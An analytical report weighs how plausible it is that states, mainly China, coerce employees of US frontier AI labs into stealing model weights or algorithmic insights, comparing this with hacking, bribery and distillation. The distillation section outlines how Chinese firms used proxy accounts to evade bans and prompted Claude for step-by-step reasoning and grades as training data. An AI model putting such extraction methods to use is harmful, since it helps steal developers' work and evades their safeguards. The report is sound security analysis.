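# How plausible state coercion of frontier AI lab employees is

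## What coercing a lab employee means and what a state would gain

State coercion of AI lab employees means a foreign government using threats to make someone at a leading AI company give up its secrets. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a San Francisco company gets a call from a stranger who knows where her father lives, in the country she left ten years ago, and which hospital treats him. The stranger wants a set of files. If the engineer refuses, her father will lose his treatment and the police may come for him. She doesn't want to spy for anyone, and the caller hasn't offered her money.

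The companies already treat state espionage as a threat. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting former US intelligence staff to counter it. People disagree about how much of the danger comes from calls like the one above. A government that wants the files could also break into the network, pay one of the engineer's colleagues or get its own agent hired, and some analysts think it would nearly always do one of those things instead.

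### Coercion and the other routes

Coercion means getting a person to act by threatening harm to them, their relatives, their property or their freedom. A state's leverage is whatever it can threaten. The target is an insider, the security term for anyone with legitimate access to a company's systems or knowledge, whether or not they mean harm. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

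*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, classes coercion as "extortion". In the mildest cases, a local criminal offers someone $1,000 for a small misdeed and then blackmails them over it. In the most severe, a state arrests or tortures someone's family. The study cites accusations that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless the officers spied, and reports that China has intimidated exiles around the world. These examples are evidence of what states are willing to do to people, but neither involves theft from a company.

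Recruitment is the main alternative to coercion that also uses an insider. A recruited insider acts willingly, for money, career rewards or ideology, or because they have been deceived about who is asking. Intelligence lore lists four motives for spying under the acronym MICE (money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego), and only the third involves pressure. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

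RAND points out that a recruiter can hide which government is asking and fit a false story to the target. An employee who thinks the lab is too secretive can be told the plan is to make it more open, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast can be told the plan is to slow it down. This lowers the recruiter's risk, since an employee who reports the approach may have no true information to give. Coercion is harder to disguise, because a threat to take away a father's hospital bed in a particular country largely reveals which government is behind it.

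In candidate placement, the state prepares an agent in advance and helps them get hired. RAND calls this costly but effective, and notes that the agent need not train for one particular company because employers in a field tend to screen for similar things. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) likewise distinguishes spies who pose as employees from employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying.

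Two further routes, hacking and distillation, need no knowing accomplice. Hackers steal the material through the computer systems, often after tricking someone into giving them access. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee, among others, to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which copies part of its ability from outside. US agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this to American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

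### Where the lines blur

These categories can overlap, because an operation that starts as recruitment can end as coercion. RAND describes how an attacker can create leverage by persuading someone to copy one file as a harmless favour, then telling them it was a serious offence and threatening to report them unless they continue. The same two people are involved throughout, and no relative is in danger.

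A scenario in the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024) illustrates how long the friendly phase can last. At a conference abroad, another delegate asks an employee increasingly probing questions about her firm's technology. They stay in touch on a networking site, she is offered paid travel, and over three years she takes dozens of confidential documents. The booklet describes the scenario as an amalgam of realistic situations. Nobody threatens her in it, but after the first document her handlers could end her career by exposing her, even if they never mentioned it.

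Legal duties also make it harder to tell whether an employee was coerced. The same booklet says that China's National Security Law of 2015 and National Intelligence Law of 2017 compel citizens to help the state in security matters on request, including Chinese citizens who work at foreign companies' sites in China. Its example is Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who enlisted Chinese employees of a French aerospace company at its plant in China and had one of them put malware on a visiting manager's laptop. The booklet says the employees were "recruited" but not whether they were motivated by money, patriotism or fear of the law. The case also combines insider help with hacking, since the insider's task was to make a hack possible.

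A workable test is whether refusing would leave the person, or someone close to them, worse off than before the approach. If so, the approach was coercion; if they would only forgo a reward, it was recruitment. The test can be hard to apply. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes pressure that begins with limits on the healthcare or career prospects of relatives in China and escalates from there. If an engineer abroad refuses and their brother in China isn't promoted, that might be a punishment or a withheld favour, and the engineer may never find out which.

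### What there is to steal

The most discussed gain for a state is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. They result from the developer's computing, data and know-how, and are expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

A thief skips nearly all of it. RAND lists only two things that someone with the weights still needs. One is the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the file. The other is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A copied set of weights is therefore a working product, which its new owner can run without the developer's monitoring or restrictions and train further for purposes the developer would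 refuse.

Harris and Harris argue that when a model's weights are stolen, the victim's advantage in base models falls to zero at once, or below zero if the thief has discoveries of its own to add. They concede that the victim could stay ahead overall by having more computers to run the model on. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood gave the general estimate of China's lag at the frontier as about seven months. Stealing the newest American weights would close that gap on the day they arrived, but it would start to open again when the American lab trained its next model.

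A state could also gain algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, which stay useful for longer than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the work on weights, sorts them into ways to design and train a model, ways to improve it after the main training, and ways to run it cheaply or well. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year. Someone who has the insights can apply them to successive generations of models, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as the capacity to build frontier AI, whereas weights give only the use of one instance.

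Some insights are also very small. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. These are beliefs reported in interviews, and not every insight is that small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but they agree that size and value are poorly correlated. Their example of a compact insight is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. They say it could leak through an overheard phone call.

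An insight is useful only to a recipient with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, which China's leading AI companies have. It also loses its value once others find it independently. Harris and Harris cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof of how valuable such ideas are, because it used three simple techniques to become more than ten times as efficient. But DeepSeek published those techniques itself, and a country whose own companies produce ideas of that quality has somewhat less reason to threaten anyone for them.

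Handing over model weights would require something quite different of the engineer in the hypothetical case than passing on an insight. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and the lab's security team could notice a transfer of that size. She may already have the insight in her head, and could pass it on during a visit to her father without touching a company computer, even a year after leaving the job.

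### From threat to theft

A coerced theft requires six things to be true together.

1. The state wants what the lab has.
2. It prefers threats to the other ways of getting it.
3. It has leverage over someone at the lab.
4. That person has access to the thing the state wants.
5. The person complies.
6. Nobody stops the theft.

The chance of the whole is the product of the six, each taken on the assumption that the ones before it hold. Chains like this shrink quickly. If every link had an 80 per cent chance, the whole would have about 26 per cent; at 50 per cent each it would have less than 2. (The figures are only arithmetic, and no one has measured the real ones.)

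Multiplying the probabilities of each step understates a state's chance of success for two reasons. First, the state can look for employees with useful access and exploitable weaknesses before it approaches anyone, so finding a suitable target depends more on research than on luck. Second, it can try again if an approach fails. If each approach had a one in ten chance of producing a theft and the approaches were independent, ten of them would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one theft, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. The approaches would hardly be independent, though, because a single employee who went to the FBI could put the whole lab on guard.

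Evidence on whether the state wants the asset is mixed. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian spy service, the Ministry of State Security, singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking capability. But Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told the same House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. If Chan is right, Beijing may value frontier weights less than the people who make them assume. It could still want a model that finds software flaws, either to carry out attacks or to understand the threat it faces.

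The preference for threats is harder to support from general trends. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as companies improve their other defences, and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American industry group, says that adversaries have increasingly turned to human sources for this reason. But better defences make every method that works through people more useful, bribes as much as threats.

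### Possible, likely to be tried, likely to succeed

Coercion can be "plausible" in at least three senses. It is possible if an employee with useful access has relatives the state can threaten, or is open to some other pressure. The state is likely to try coercion if it also wants the asset and thinks a threat is the best way to get it. Coercion is likely to succeed only if the employee also gives in and the lab fails to catch the theft.

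People who disagree about whether coercion is plausible often use the word in different senses. Someone who says that China could threaten a researcher's parents is making a claim about possibility, while the reply that no court has seen such a case at an AI lab is about attempts or successes, so both can be right. Even careful sources mix the senses. When RAND asked experts to score the feasibility of extortion and other methods, the score combined whether the target is vulnerable, whether the attacker is able, and whether the attacker would be willing if the theft required it. The scores were for an average technology company with basic security, and any real step towards the weights counted as a success. A high score is a reason to prepare defences, but it does not predict that a state will choose the method or obtain a model by using it.

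This report concerns foreign states coercing the staff of US labs. China is the main case because most of the sources concern it, but IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, also names Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. In each case, leverage depends on what a government can reach. The engineer whose father is in hospital is more exposed than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio, but no less loyal.

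## The view that coercion is a leading route to theft

Those who rank coercion among the main dangers to AI labs start from the Chinese state's control of the police, courts and passport offices where many researchers' parents and siblings live, which lets it threaten a relative with little effort or expense. An official can hold up a prescription or refuse a travel permit in an afternoon. A bribe big enough to tempt a well-paid engineer costs far more, and works only on someone willing to sell secrets. A threat can also work on an employee who is loyal to the company and to the United States, and who would pass any background check for debts, grudges or political sympathies.

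An insider is also already past the network defences that a hacker must get through before reaching anything of value. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying a file of model weights, though the file is large, would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled access".

The last premise is that many people at American labs have ties to China. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, argues that a company's secrets are only as safe as the least trustworthy researcher who holds them. On this reasoning the average employee's resolve hardly matters, because the state needs only one person to give in. Suppose a lab had 200 employees whom China could threaten, and each had a one in a hundred chance of complying. The chance that at least one would comply is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. (The inputs are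 invented, but they show why holders of this view care so much about the size of the pool.)

### The Gladstone report

Harris and Harris make the fullest case for this view in their Gladstone AI report of April 2025. They spent a year studying how the US government could secure a national project to build superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks). They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, former government hackers, lab researchers and executives, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They conclude that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), and add in a footnote that other powers have probably penetrated them too.

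"Penetrated" covers much more than threatened employees. Most of the public incidents Harris and Harris cite in support are hacks, such as a Chinese group's attempts to trick OpenAI staff with tailored emails and the theft of a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data in the cloud. The only public insider case they cite is that of a former Google engineer who took trade secrets. Later in the report, they attribute almost the same judgement to one former defence official with extensive counterintelligence experience.

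The report discusses coercion in a chapter on personnel security, which takes up about three of its 62 pages. Harris and Harris write that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of top-level policy, and gets them to collect intelligence by using their family, financial and other ties to the mainland as leverage. Intelligence professionals who had worked against these operations told Harris and Harris that the pressure escalates from limits on relatives' healthcare and careers to the confiscation of personal assets, then to the imprisonment or disappearance of relatives, and finally to physical intimidation inside the United States.

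Gradual escalation like this lets the state start with minor threats. An employee who would go straight to the FBI if a brother were kidnapped may not do so if the brother only missed a promotion, and may already have handed something over by the time the threats become serious.

Public sources mostly say the ministry looks for Chinese nationals. But several former defence and intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that it prioritizes ethnicity, so the brothers consider some US citizens of Chinese origin exposed, particularly those with family or money in China. They also quote a senior researcher at a leading lab, who said well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born and a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals.

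The chapter contains two cases. In the first, a former senior national security executive recalled a power cut in Oakland that knocked out the internet on most of the Berkeley campus. The executive said the Chinese students in one dormitory panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared the consequences of missing a check-in: "maybe your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up". In the second, a former senior intelligence official said China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely accessible to university students there. The official called these cases non-public and gave no details that Harris and Harris could print.

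Their account of the labs' own defences is stronger evidence for the argument than either story. A former OpenAI researcher told them of a flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and of a second that would have let any employee move weights off the servers undetected. The researcher said that colleagues had reported both flaws and that months passed without a fix. If that is right, a state could have had a chance at the weights by threatening almost any employee. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to and that they "appear outdated".

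Harris and Harris place insider threats under one of four main challenges; the other three are weak supply chains, loss of control over AI systems and poor oversight. Harris and Harris don't rank coercion against hacking or bribery. They claim that pressure through relatives is the ministry's routine way of turning ethnic Chinese into sources, and that the labs are full of people it could work on. They also write that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, and they recommend intense vetting, including questions about where relatives live, along with continuous monitoring and a faster clearance process that would still admit foreign talent.

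### How much of it is on the record

The personnel chapter cites public documents for its general claim that China spies on American technology, including a Justice Department file and a survey of Chinese espionage cases by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. For intimidation on American soil, it cites an opinion article in The Hill about illegal Chinese police stations. Harris and Harris give no example from these sources of a lab employee being threatened.

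Everything in the chapter that is specific to coercion comes from unnamed sources. Former intelligence officers often can't speak on the record, so this is no sign of bad faith, but outsiders can't check the accounts. No one in the chapter describes being threatened, or knowing a lab employee who was. The Berkeley story passed from the students to a resident assistant, then to counterintelligence staff, then to the executive, and then to the authors. The word "maybe" in it suggests that the missing insulin was an example of what students feared rather than something that had happened. Nobody in the story steals anything, so it is at most evidence that China closely controls its students abroad. The account of the Google research does describe a theft, but the thief could have been a hacker, a bribed employee or a coerced one.

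The report is heavily redacted, but the missing text seems unlikely to contain proof of coercion, because the personnel chapter has only two redactions. One removes the name of the place where the executive was working at the time of the power cut, and the other removes details of government powers that could help with staff who fail vetting. Its authors told Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House. Judging by the gaps, the additional material in that version had much more to do with sabotaging data centres than with coercing engineers.

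The 100 interviews are also weaker evidence on this question than they sound, because most of the specialists were interviewed about other subjects, such as power supplies, chips and constitutional law. Even the lab insiders were often guessing. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders knew China had "probably penetrated them", but also said this was "just my guess".

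### The warning that came before

The idea that states threaten AI researchers predates Gladstone's report. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired after he wrote a memo criticising its security, published an influential set of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, gives a 16-item list of what intelligence agencies have done or could do. The fifteenth item includes threatening employees, along with planting spies and seducing or cajoling staff. Aschenbrenner wrote that this "happens effectively at large scales, but is less public", and gave no example.

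The essay is mostly about how little effort a thief would need. Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some of them discussed their work at parties in San Francisco. He said a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to change employers. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said it was his "own assumption" that the labs were fully penetrated and thought China could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops.

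Situational Awareness treats coercion as one method among many and gives more attention to paid recruitment. It adds an argument about timing to the case for coercion. Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders had not yet grasped what advanced AI would be worth. Once they did, he expected every intelligence service to make AI its top priority and use "extraordinary means" that it had so far held back. On this argument, a shortage of coercion cases in 2024 would be weak evidence that coercion will be rare in 2027. The essay also predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the forecast is very hard to score because most of the leaks would be secret.

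### Who has said what since

The Harrises discussed insiders in *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution after their report came out. Edouard Harris cited Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union even though the Manhattan Project was reading its scientists' mail. Jeremie Harris cited executives who left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to found a Chinese rival, SMIC, and, he said, took TSMC's technology with them. Both examples show that one insider can do enormous damage, but neither involves a threat. Fuchs acted from communist conviction, and the executives wanted to build a company.

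Of the later writers, Mahmood comes closest to putting coercion first. The House testimony names compromised insiders and cyber intrusion as the most serious ways for China to take the labs' secrets, without ranking them. It adds that the two reinforce each other, since an insider can tell hackers where to look and help cover their tracks. The argument about insiders rests largely on compulsion. About 38 per cent of top AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees in China, and Mahmood infers that the vast majority of those are Chinese nationals. Mahmood argues that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law leaves them "little choice but to comply", and that Chinese spies put immense pressure on nationals who do research abroad. The source cited for that pressure is an investigation into espionage at Stanford University, so the evidence again concerns a campus.

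A companion paper, Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, repeats the argument and calls the result a "tremendous insider threat". It also borrows Aschenbrenner's line about the $100 million job offer, so even this paper presents bribery alongside compulsion. The legal step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese statute can't force an engineer in San Francisco to do anything unless the state can also punish a refusal. If the engineer doesn't plan to return to China, the state would have to reach their relatives or property. The law may make a demand sound official, but it adds few people to those China could already threaten.

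At a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar named "access, coercion, and incentives" as the three levers of the party's influence work. He said the party exploits family ties in China, business interests and worries about immigration status. Moolenaar was describing pressure on officials, universities and Chinese communities, and getting them to pass along information was one of several aims. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed that China pushes all three levers hardest on people of Chinese descent, because it can reach them. But he also said that China starts from what it needs and uses whatever means are available. When asked about the theft of American AI models, Shedd talked about distillation.

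Other officials and analysts are sometimes cited in support of the coercion view, although they speak of insiders or espionage in general. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 to organise around three threats to the labs: cyber penetration, insider compromise and distillation. On insiders, he advises watching for privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, and he doesn't mention threats to families. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, likewise listed insider threats alongside intrusions and distillation, and warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone. When Luisa Rodriguez asked the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo how plausible it was that China would steal a frontier model's weights, he answered "Quite plausible" and then discussed hacking.

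These sources are less independent than they appear, because several draw on the Gladstone report. Their shared evidence is mostly one set of anonymous interviews. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, relies on the report for his description of the labs, though he calls for vetting and clearances without singling out coercion. Mahmood cites it for the belief that states regularly steal model weights. Two senators repeated its account of intimidation in a letter to nine AI companies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

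Mahmood, Feith and the senators also all cite the case of Linwei Ding, though none of them says that anyone threatened him. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Mahmood says that a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers set off the thefts. Feith says that Ding was secretly building a business in China, and the senators say that Chinese policies encouraging the AI industry motivated him.

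### From pressure abroad to theft from a lab

The case for coercion as a leading route therefore rests on an inference from two premises, that China coerces people abroad and that many AI researchers have ties to China. Both premises are credible. At the June hearing Michael Lucci, who runs a group that advises American states on foreign threats, testified that Chinese-Americans had received threats after speaking in favour of security laws in Texas. But the premises alone don't show that China is probably stealing from the labs by coercing their staff, since they would be just as true if China used threats only against its critics and stole from the labs by hacking.

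China's treatment of dissidents shows that the state has the means to coerce people and few scruples about doing so, but it is weaker evidence that threats would be a good way to get model weights. Silencing a critic is easier than stealing from a company. The critic only has to stop talking, and a failed threat leaves the state roughly where it started. A coerced engineer has to do something difficult, perhaps for months, among colleagues who might notice. If she goes to the authorities instead, China may lose its other sources at the lab too.

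A large pool of possible targets also helps the state less than the figure of 87 per cent suggests, because that calculation ignores the people who would report the approach. Suppose that each person the state threatens has a 1 per cent chance of complying and a 20 per cent chance of telling the FBI. If the state approached them one by one, the chance of somebody complying before anybody reported would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5 per cent. If only 1 per cent would report, the chance would be 50 per cent. Holders of the view can fairly reply that a person whose mother may lose her medicine has a strong reason to keep quiet, and that a careful service would study its targets and approach only the most promising. The argument then depends much more on how well China can select targets than on how many there are.

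If secrets leak at parties and any employee can walk off with the weights, threats would work, but a state would have little need for them. Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that a state avoids revealing everything it can do and uses the mildest action that has the effect it wants. By that reasoning, China would first collect what leaks, then turn to threats once the labs became harder to steal from. This fits Aschenbrenner's forecast better than the claim that coercion is already a main route to theft.

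Some objections concern the choice of suspects. At the June hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda cited American counterintelligence assessments that Chinese agencies choose targets mainly for their access or expertise, and said that many known spies for China were not of Chinese descent. She argued that concentrating on ethnicity creates a "self-imposed blind spot". Shedd replied that both could be true, since China recruits other people when it can't lean on ethnic Chinese. John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, suggested making it easier for foreign researchers to bring their families to the United States, so that a foreign government could no longer use those relatives as leverage. If such leverage is as powerful as Harris and Harris believe, this would remove some of it, which vetting can't do.

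Proponents of this view explain the lack of known cases of coerced lab employees by saying that successful secret operations leave little trace. Moolenaar said that coercive tactics are often "deliberately obscured", and the Harrises' sources described cases that the public has never heard about. This explanation is reasonable, and intelligence officers may well know of incidents that they can't describe. But it isn't a reason to rank coercion above hacking or bribery, because a competent service hides those too. At most, it suggests that coerced thefts are probably a somewhat larger share of all thefts than of known ones, since someone who has sold secrets may boast or spend too freely, while someone protecting a parent has every reason to stay silent.

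## The view that hacking, copying and paid recruitment matter more

On the opposing view, a state that can frighten an engineer will seldom find it worth doing. It can hack the lab's network from China, train its own model on the outputs of the lab's model, hire former employees or pay a current one. A threat is riskier than any of these because it gives the engineer a grievance and something to report to the FBI. Someone who takes this view can accept everything Harris and Harris say about the reach of Chinese officials and still think those officials rarely use it to steal from companies.

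Few people have directly argued that hacking, copying and paid recruitment matter more than coercion. The case comes mostly from companies, officials and analysts who write about one of these routes and never mention threats against staff. That omission is only weak evidence that coercion matters less, since a company reporting abuse of its product has no reason to discuss such threats. But these sources do show how much a state or its companies can get without coercing an insider.

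### Breaking in

*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives a history of Chinese theft from American companies. Tromblay was an analyst in US intelligence for more than two decades. In 2009, a Google employee clicked on a link in a message and let in the hackers behind Operation Aurora, who stole parts of the company's source code and attacked several dozen other corporations. The employee helped unknowingly, so the hackers didn't need to use bribes or threats.

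The hackers also run little personal risk. In 2014 the United States indicted five members of a Chinese military hacking unit, but an indictment does little to someone who stays in China. Working through people was riskier for Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer behind the malware at the French company's plant. He courted an engineer at GE Aviation with an invitation to lecture, stayed friendly throughout, and travelled to Belgium in 2018 to collect files from him. The authorities arrested Xu there, and he became the first officer of his ministry to stand trial in an American court.

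Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hackers it tracks, though this covers only what Google noticed. The argument for hacking as the main route to model weights therefore relies on evidence from other industries, much as the argument for coercion relies on the treatment of exiles, but hackers have a long record of stealing from companies.

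### Copying from outside

Distillation is much better documented at the frontier labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

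The exchanges gave the companies several kinds of training material. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives another model worked solutions to imitate. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, whereas a spy who had stolen the old model's weights would have had to steal the new ones as well.

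Anthropic's later counts are much larger. Lawfare reported on the company's letter to US lawmakers accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarised figures that Anthropic published in September. The counts cover different periods, some of which overlap, so the rows below can't be added up.

| Company | Period (2026) | Exchanges with Claude | Reported by |
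|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February | over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | up to February | over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | up to February | over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million, from over 25,000 accounts | Lawfare |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | EconoTimes |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | EconoTimes |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | EconoTimes |
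| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | EconoTimes |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | EconoTimes |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over 92 days come to about 1.6 million a day.

Google and OpenAI made similar disclosures in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the attack as it happened. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without naming China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw OpenAI's memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP for Reuters, report that it said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's restrictions by using third parties to disguise where requests came from. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation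 Campaigns* compares the three disclosures and gives numbers of accounts and exchanges only for Anthropic's.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the accusation in a memo to the heads of government departments. The memo, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* examines in detail, says that foreign entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Asia Times quotes Kratsios as saying they use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. He promised to share information with the labs, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. (The memo is about people querying models, although the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)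 described it as being about foreigners breaking into American networks.) In September three US agencies named six Chinese companies and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

All these figures come from the accusers. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Even if the figures are right, they measure how much the companies took rather than how much it helped them. Just Security points out that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one Chinese lab's work. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that when the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of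 copying Anthropic's Fable model, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models drew on OpenAI's.

Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that when a company offers its model as a service, thieves can copy some of the model's abilities without breaking in. By the same reasoning, they can do so without threatening anyone, though Google doesn't draw that conclusion. Neither Google nor Anthropic discusses threats to staff in its account of distillation, so these accounts don't show that either company ranks coercion low.

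Distillation can't replace an insider for every purpose. Kratsios wrote that the copies do not match the full performance of the original. Outsiders also can't query a model that the lab hasn't released, and a released model's answers reveal little about how the lab trained it. The distillers are also companies. DeepSeek can't use the police to pressure someone's family, so its choice of method is poor evidence of what the Ministry of State Security would choose.

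Copying from outside is also getting harder. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported early results in October suggesting that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to collect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that the crackdown and tighter chip controls were putting Chinese progress at risk. If the safeguards hold, insiders will become more valuable to China, and copying will be a weaker reason to discount coercion.

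### Paying people who are willing

Tromblay calls insiders the "most damaging vector" of Chinese economic espionage, but nearly all the insiders in the study acted because they wanted something, not because they were coerced. Tromblay emphasises China's talent programmes, especially Thousand Talents, which began in 2008 and encouraged scientists to bring their research to China. In 2019, by a New York Times count that Tromblay cites, 600 of its recruits worked for American companies. After US investigators took an interest, China removed the list of members from the internet and launched a successor, which seeks people in senior posts at internationally known companies. Tromblay writes that recruits turned to theft for "patriotism or profit".

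Xiaorong You, for example, was an engineer at Coca-Cola with access to secret formulas for coating food packaging that had cost their owners about $120 million to develop. A Chinese company agreed to pay her and to help her win talent awards. She photographed her screen to get round the security software, then took a job at Eastman Chemical partly to steal more. Dongfan Chung, who worked for Rockwell and then Boeing, wrote to a Chinese institute in 1979 to volunteer. In 2006 the FBI found more than 250,000 pages from defence contractors in and under his house. The Google engineer Linwei Ding, who also applied to a talent programme, is a similar case.

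Threats cost less than bribes, as those who rank coercion highly argue, but the saving may not matter much to a government. In the early 1990s the chemical company DuPont wanted $75 million to license its method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Subsidiaries of a Chinese state company later got much of the technology through two contracts with a California consultant, Walter Liew, worth $6.2 million and $17.8 million, together about a third of DuPont's price. Tromblay also describes a bonus scheme that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, set up in 2013 to reward employees who obtained competitors' secrets.

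Tromblay uses the word "coercive" for the Communist Party's growing use of party cells inside companies, but never discusses threats against employees or their families. The study therefore ranks insiders above hackers without estimating how many insiders acted under pressure. Its cases also come largely from American prosecutions, which skews them towards paid recruitment. A talent programme leaves applications, contracts and bank transfers as evidence, while a threat made over the telephone may leave none.

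### Knowledge that leaves openly

Much valuable knowledge leaves American labs without anyone stealing it, because researchers publish, change jobs and go home to found companies. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Meta before starting the company in 2023. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. China also has many researchers of its own. EconoTimes reported that in a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States.

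The line between hiring and theft isn't always clear. Tromblay describes TuSimple, a self-driving truck company based in California, whose staff in Beijing routinely downloaded source code written by its American engineers. Tromblay also describes the Silicon Valley offices of Chinese companies such as Baidu as places where an employee can easily pass on a former employer's secrets, but only suspects this of Baidu's office and documents no case there.

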